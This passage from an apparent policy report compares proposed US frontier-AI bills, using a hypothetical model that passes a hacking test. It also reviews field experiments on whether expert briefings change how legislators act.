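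Under the July version of FRONTIER, passing the test does not start the 72-hour clock, because nobody has stolen anything, been harmed or lost control of the model. Northlight must follow its framework, which may require stronger safeguards before anyone uses the model. If it sent its last quarterly summary of internal risks on 15 February, the next is due on 15 May, two weeks after the public launch.

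The government would probably hear sooner through the verifier. If the verifier asked for recent test results on 10 March and decided on the 17th that its last favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the under secretary and Northlight. If it also found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. If none of this happened, Northlight would still have to report on the model by 1 April. It could keep that report from the public if the partner release was confidential for security reasons, but would have to send it to the under secretary. Officials would therefore learn of the model no later than 29 days after the test, and by then Northlight's staff could have been using it for a month.

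The secretary could then order Northlight to stop. A provisional order issued on 24 March would reach four congressional committees by the 27th and expire no later than 8 May. Northlight would have until 3 April to ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. But the secretary may act only against a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Six successes on a practice network may not be enough to show such a risk. If the secretary issues no order, Congress gets no notice of the test under the bill.

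Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would find out when Northlight applied for approval, at some point before release. The default is reversed because the model stays off the market until officials agree, which gives Northlight the stronger reason to produce evidence quickly. But requiring approval before release does not in itself control what the company's own staff do with the model in March, which matters because the summer's break-ins happened during tests.

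With SAFE AI evaluators on site, the government could know on 3 March, before internal use began, if the evaluators could see the test and understand the conditions in which staff ran it. Transformer notes that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a developer that finished such a model soon after the bill passed would face few of them.

### The argument over blocking and delay

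Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders in September that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. Supporters of a blocking power can also point to the government's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, which showed that officials would take a model offline using export controls not written for that purpose. FRONTIER would require officials to state their reasons, hold a hearing and tell Congress within three days, in unclassified form as far as practicable. These requirements would meet most of the requests that House members and senators made in their letters that summer.

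But the July text makes this the only way any official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Restrictions would be more predictable for companies, but officials could not improvise in a case the drafters had not foreseen.

The main objection to approval before release is delay, which depends on how well the reviewing agency is staffed. As a rough estimate, five developers each releasing four major models a year would require 20 reviews. At 45 days each, the period in Mark Warner's bill, that is 900 days of reviewing a year, or an average of about 2.5 reviews under way at any time. If each review needed 15 specialists, the agency would need about 37. At $250,000 a person, they would cost more than $9 million, nearly the whole $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre, before it paid for any computing.

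So the centre could not manage it as it stood in November, though a well-funded agency could. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made the same point about a testing requirement in a different policy blueprint, which would bind only as far as the testing centre had the staff and tools. The institute also thought that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That is an argument against FRONTIER's verifiers, since somebody would have to build the profession first.

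The other common complaint concerns trade secrets. The technology trade group NetChoice raised it about the June draft's audits and data sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text lets companies redact published reports and restrict what auditors copy or take away. It does not let them withhold relevant material from the auditor, which would defeat the purpose of the audit.

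### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Frontier AI is unusually vulnerable to it because the industry has few companies and employs most of the experts. Preventing staff from moving back and forth between the agency and the laboratories would be hard.

Another weakness of FRONTIER is that a very large developer chooses its own verifier and presumably pays it, as companies pay their financial auditors. A verifier that loses one of five possible clients loses a fifth of its market. The July text tries to limit this dependence with licences that require independence from the AI industry, disclosure of funding, and special assessments ordered by the under secretary. It would also have GAO report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers are independent. These protections are useful, but they would work better if the government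 assigned the verifiers and paid them from a fee on developers.

A company can also influence the law before any agency exists. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company said it would revise the draft.

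Companies routinely write draft bills, and members may use, change or ignore them. The leak made the difference in this case. Before it, the lawmakers who had the draft were reading a technical text supplied by a company it would govern, without comments from any rival expert. They had several such comments within four days of the draft's publication.

Opponents of regulation also cite capture, arguing that large companies welcome rules that small ones can't afford. FRONTIER's tiers are meant to address this objection, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, told Ripon Advance that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" at the frontier. The argument is weaker against a bill whose heaviest duties apply only after a company has spent $10 billion than against a licence that every developer needs.

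### Narrower bills

Several members focused on a single problem instead. Ted Lieu and Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran want AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate. A House kill switch bill unveiled two days after OpenAI disclosed its hack would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Engineers can readily add a switch to a model running in the company's own data centre, but the switch is little use once someone has copied the weights.

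A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). In Northlight's case, such a duty would cover the test result itself, which FRONTIER's incident clause does not. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's testing centre to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. The House Science Committee (2026) worked on H.R. 9363, which would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation by statute, so that no president could close it by order.

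These bills mostly help the government gather information, and they require less of companies than a general framework does. Even so, they have not moved quickly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The next Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce unfinished bills the same week, but the committees have to start over.

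Democratic control of the Senate will help some proposals more than others. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has asked for something closer to the MONITOR Act than to the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft. Schiff will still need Republican votes to reach 60, and a compulsory approval system goes well beyond anything President Trump has accepted. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill already has a Republican sponsor and lacks the override of state law that Democrats would object to. It may be easier to build on, though it has waited more than a year for a vote.

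For now, Casar is seeking a narrower ban than one on superintelligence. According to Reason, he said in November that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, so a ban would have to specify how much human involvement would exempt a project.

Some members want new committees as well as new bills. The bipartisan House select committee Lieu has suggested would provide a permanent staff for AI and one place for testimony, and a Senate committee on AI would do the same. Either chamber can create one by its own vote, without the president's approval. A select committee that can only hold hearings and write reports may, like the House task force of 2024, give sound advice that other committees ignore. But letting it mark up bills would take part of the subject from Commerce, Judiciary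 and Homeland Security, which all want it. A Senate version would compete with Maggie Hassan's plans for early hearings on AI risks at Homeland Security.

House members announced the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group, on 19 November, the day the SAFE AI outline came out. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). George Whitesides, a California Democrat, chairs it with Moran and Beyer, who served on the 2024 task force and now sponsors the SAFE AI Act. In September, Subramanyam and South Carolina Republican Russell Fry were founding the Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses, which also wants to start work on a federal framework.

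Whitesides's caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and government officials brief members, especially after a security incident. It also wants to equip members who do not sit on the relevant committees, who cast most of the votes on any bill and, like Marjorie Taylor Greene in 2025, may not know what is in it. Smalley called seven Republicans a notable number given the White House's opposition to regulating AI, though seven is a small share of the party. A caucus cannot subpoena anyone, so after the next incident its members will hear from the company involved only if the company agrees to come.

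## Experiments on whether briefings change what legislators do

The organisers of the new House caucus assume that members who hear from experts will legislate differently. Recent briefings cannot be used to test this, because nobody knows what the same members would have done without them. Political scientists have tested the idea by randomly choosing which politicians receive information. Their results suggest that a briefing changes what some legislators do, usually by a modest amount, but none of the experiments involved a bill on frontier models.

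### Why past briefings cannot show cause

Leaders tend to arrange briefings when they already want to act. Schumer presented his SAFE Innovation framework eight days after the first all-senators briefing of 2023, and Sanders had already proposed a pause in AI development when he invited colleagues to hear from Hinton and Tegmark. If a law had followed either briefing, the leader's desire to act could have led to both.

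Public alarm can also lead to both. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff found that federal policymakers tend to pay attention to AI after the public has discussed it. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, found that state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians when they set their priorities.

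Members also choose whether to attend, so those who go to a briefing may already differ from those who don't. Suppose 40 of the 70 senators who attend later support a bill (57%), compared with 6 of the 30 who stay away (20%). If senators who were already worried were more likely to attend, that gap could appear even if the speakers taught them nothing. The Insight Forums have this problem, since they had no comparison group and few Republicans came to the later ones.

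A researcher can avoid these problems by choosing at random which legislators get a briefing. The briefed and unbriefed groups should then be alike on average in party, interests and prior opinions, so a large enough difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the briefing.

### Staff briefings on veterans' bills

Adam Zelizer ran the most relevant experiment while he was an intern for a bipartisan veterans' caucus in an unnamed state legislature. He selected 76 legislators and 16 bills, and randomly chose four of the bills to brief each legislator on (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). This gave him 304 legislator-bill pairs with a briefing and 912 without. Every legislator he approached agreed to meet.

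In each one-on-one meeting, Zelizer handed over a short report on the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards a limit on scholarships, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He did not discuss which politicians or interest groups supported the bills.

Zelizer then counted cosponsorships, in which legislators publicly add their names to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they had a briefing and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). When he adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the estimate was 5.0 points.

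Legislators cosponsored 41 times after the 304 briefings. At the unbriefed rate they would have done so about 25 times, so the briefings produced roughly 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every 19 briefings. Each meeting included briefings on four bills, so Zelizer needed about five meetings for each extra cosponsorship. The estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from 10 to 91 briefings per extra cosponsorship.

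The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor (5.8 points) as for the others (5.2), which suggests that legislators learned something about the bills' contents. If the meetings had only alerted them to bills they had not noticed, the effect should have been smaller for bills that reached the floor, where everyone would hear of them.

The briefings worked mainly on legislators who already tended to cosponsor the same colleague's other bills, and made little difference to those who rarely did. Zelizer treats this pattern as suggestive, because he could not assign legislators' sympathies at random. If the pattern holds more widely, briefings can help the sponsor of an AI bill turn quiet sympathisers into public supporters but will win over few opponents.

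One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which Zelizer pointed out in his briefings. The sponsor corrected it before the floor debate, but legislators who had heard about the error were still 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, from a base of 93%. The estimate comes from a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, and its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted it) is 9 points. Even so, briefings on AI could have the same problem, because a model or a bill may change soon after members hear about it.

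### Effects on officemates

Most legislators in that state share a suite with one or two colleagues, whom they largely choose. The following year Zelizer repeated the experiment with 81 legislators and 16 new bills, and set up the random assignment so that he never briefed two officemates on the same bill. He then combined the two years to compare legislators whose officemate had a briefing with legislators in suites where nobody did. The table gives the increase in cosponsorship in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

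| Bills | Legislator briefed | Only an officemate briefed | Both briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 (1.9) | 3.5 (1.6) | 11.8 (2.9) |
| Reached the floor | 3.4 (3.3) | 8.6 (2.9) | 13.9 (5.0) |
| Failed in committee | 5.2 (2.2) | 0.3 (1.9) | 9.5 (3.6) |

Across all the bills, the effect on an officemate was nearly 80% as large as the effect on the legislator Zelizer briefed. If each briefed legislator has one officemate, ten extra cosponsorships from briefed legislators should lead to roughly eight more from officemates who were not in the meeting. An estimate of one extra cosponsor per 19 briefings may therefore understate a briefing's total effect.

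Chance probably accounts for some of the 8.6 in the second row, because it would be odd if news from an officemate were more persuasive than the briefing itself. But the contrast with bills that failed in committee makes sense, because legislators have little reason to ask a colleague about a bill they will never vote on. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, adds that briefings began to show an effect in the eighth or ninth week of a session of about fourteen weeks, and the effect on officemates appeared in the tenth week or later.

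In the second year, a veterans' advocate gave some of the briefings in place of Zelizer. The advocate raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points and Zelizer by 4.4, according to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018). Each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so this comparison alone does not show that legislators trusted Zelizer, the staffer, more. *Limits of Lobbying* reports more evidence from four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, one of which is probably this same experiment. In them, a nonpartisan staffer influenced legislators more than advocates or professional lobbyists did. An AI company's briefer has more technical knowledge than any of these people, but is in the same position as a lobbyist.

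Zelizer also tested group discussion. Members of a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators drew bills at random and discussed them at their meetings. The bills they discussed gained cosponsors and votes, with the largest gains among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Without a discussion, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party even when its sponsor's voting record was close to their own. Discussion nearly eliminated this reluctance. The one-on-one briefings had mostly influenced a sponsor's natural allies, so an organiser who needs votes from both parties may do better to hold group discussions.

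### Emails about AI policy

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, ran an experiment using messages about AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, they worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions of the message. Some offices received expert information with a fact sheet, some received a story, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Half of the versions emphasised economic and international competition, and half emphasised ethics. One story concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

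Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked on the further material, or registered for or attended a webinar in December. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, and they concluded that the two worked equally well (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Legislators responded as much to the ethical messages as to the economic ones, whatever their party, according to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

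These are relative increases, whereas Zelizer's figures are in percentage points. For example, if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the control message, a 28% increase would mean about 13 in 100. Some of the clicks may have come from aides rather than legislators. The experiment shows what gets an office to look at AI policy, but it did not measure what anyone learned or how any legislator voted.

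Legislators in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests that briefings can reach beginners. But legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the offices with the fewest other sources of advice were less likely to take up the offer. Optional briefings could widen the gap between well-informed and poorly informed offices.

### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

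The largest experiment on actual policy took place in Brazil, where mayors directly control many local decisions. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. They invited 881 of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described studies showing that such letters raise tax payments and gave the mayors a printed summary.

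Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 31.7% used reminders. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the evidence for an effect is only suggestive. Finance officials gave much the same answers as mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just trying to please the researchers.

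Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. If the estimate is right, one more municipality adopted the letters for about every ten mayors who attended, or about every 26 invited. The researchers estimated the effect of attending by comparing everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. Comparing attendees with non-attendees would have mixed up the effect of the session with the effect of education, because mayors with a university degree were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than those without one.

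In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested how 764 local officials, most of them mayors, weigh evidence. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's result. Most changed their beliefs after seeing it, but about a quarter did not. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but not by enough. When one study had almost 11 times as many participants as another, the officials gave it only 1.8 times the weight on the researchers' measure. Members of Congress who made the same mistake would give too much weight to a demonstration with five successes compared with a test of a thousand attempts.

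### What state legislators thought about AI

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022. In both parties, most respondents were concerned about AI and wanted to act. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, and 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

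The parties disagreed about the means. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise, and they thought it much more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics second among seven sources of advice on ethical and social questions, so both may accept academics as briefers.

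Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part (129 of 7,355), and they were probably more interested in AI than the rest. Their answers also predate today's models. Still, the answers are consistent with the Senate talks of 2026, in which senators who agreed that AI was dangerous could not agree on a bill.

Jacobson and colleagues also compared two Colorado bills. In 2021 no academic testified on a bill about insurers' use of AI, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. The academics may have helped, but the bills also differed in other ways. Insurance companies had fought the first one hard, and the debate over it had centred on racial discrimination, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the witnesses.

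### Expertise inside a legislature

Researchers cannot easily assign research offices to legislatures at random, so evidence on permanent expertise comes from changes in institutions. Zelizer found one such case in the same state, where the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation. After that, the share of veterans' bills that the median member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7% in the House and from 15.9% to 10.5% in the Senate. Cosponsorship of other bills showed no similar decline.

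This fits the idea that the committee had supplied information members needed. But it is one change in one state, and the bills differed between sessions. The committee had also held hearings and worked with the state's veterans' department, so its members may have promoted bills as well as explained them. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 is even harder to interpret, because party control of Congress changed that year.

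Zelizer knew of no study that had compared a range of legislatures before and after they set up research bureaus and hired professional staff. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because a legislature that hires experts may already be planning to pass more laws.

*Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) uses changes in committee membership to study how lawmakers influence each other. When members join a committee, colleagues start to follow their lead on its subjects. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, summarises the finding as lawmakers taking cues from the best-informed members and switching whom they follow when those members change. This gives some support to the case for a select committee on AI, whose members could influence colleagues who never attend a briefing. But party leaders do not assign committee seats at random, and a new seat also brings power over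 bills, which is another reason for colleagues to pay attention.

### How far the results carry over to Congress

None of these experiments shows that briefings get laws passed. A click or a cosponsorship commits a legislator to little. Only six of the 16 bills in Zelizer's first experiment reached the House floor, and the others mostly failed because of their cost. He briefed some legislators on every bill, so he had no unbriefed bills for comparison and could not measure whether briefings helped a bill pass. The Brazilian mayors changed policy, but a mayor can order reminder letters without the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate.

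The briefings also covered unusually easy topics. Veterans' bills had support in both parties, and none of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, so few people were trying to persuade legislators otherwise. On frontier AI, a senator who leaves a briefing may hear the opposite from a company's lobbyist that afternoon. Zelizer doubted that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on an issue as prominent as President Obama's health-care law, and preemption has become that kind of issue.

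Part-time legislators with few staff may also learn more from an intern's report than senators with dozens of aides do. The difference is probably smaller for frontier models, because few of those aides have technical training.

Politicians do not want every kind of information. In a field experiment reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018), most state legislators showed no interest in learning what their constituents thought. All 76 legislators in Zelizer's study agreed to meet him, but he worked inside their building and offered help with bills they might soon have to consider.

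No one in these studies received classified information, and secrecy could weaken a briefing's effect on colleagues who did not attend. Zelizer could not tell whether officemates discussed a bill or just noticed who had cosponsored it. If they discussed it, a classified briefing would lose much of its influence on those colleagues, because senators could not repeat the reasons for their position. If they mainly noticed cosponsors, a senator who cosponsored a bill after the briefing could still lead others to support it.

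Congress could run its own test, but one briefing would not be enough. If organisers briefed 50 randomly chosen senators on an AI bill, and the briefing worked as well as Zelizer's, they could expect about seven cosponsors in that group and four among the other 50. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so they would need to repeat the random selection over many bills, as Zelizer did. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could do this with little extra effort, since it is unlikely to reach all 435 House offices at once and could choose at random which ones to brief first.
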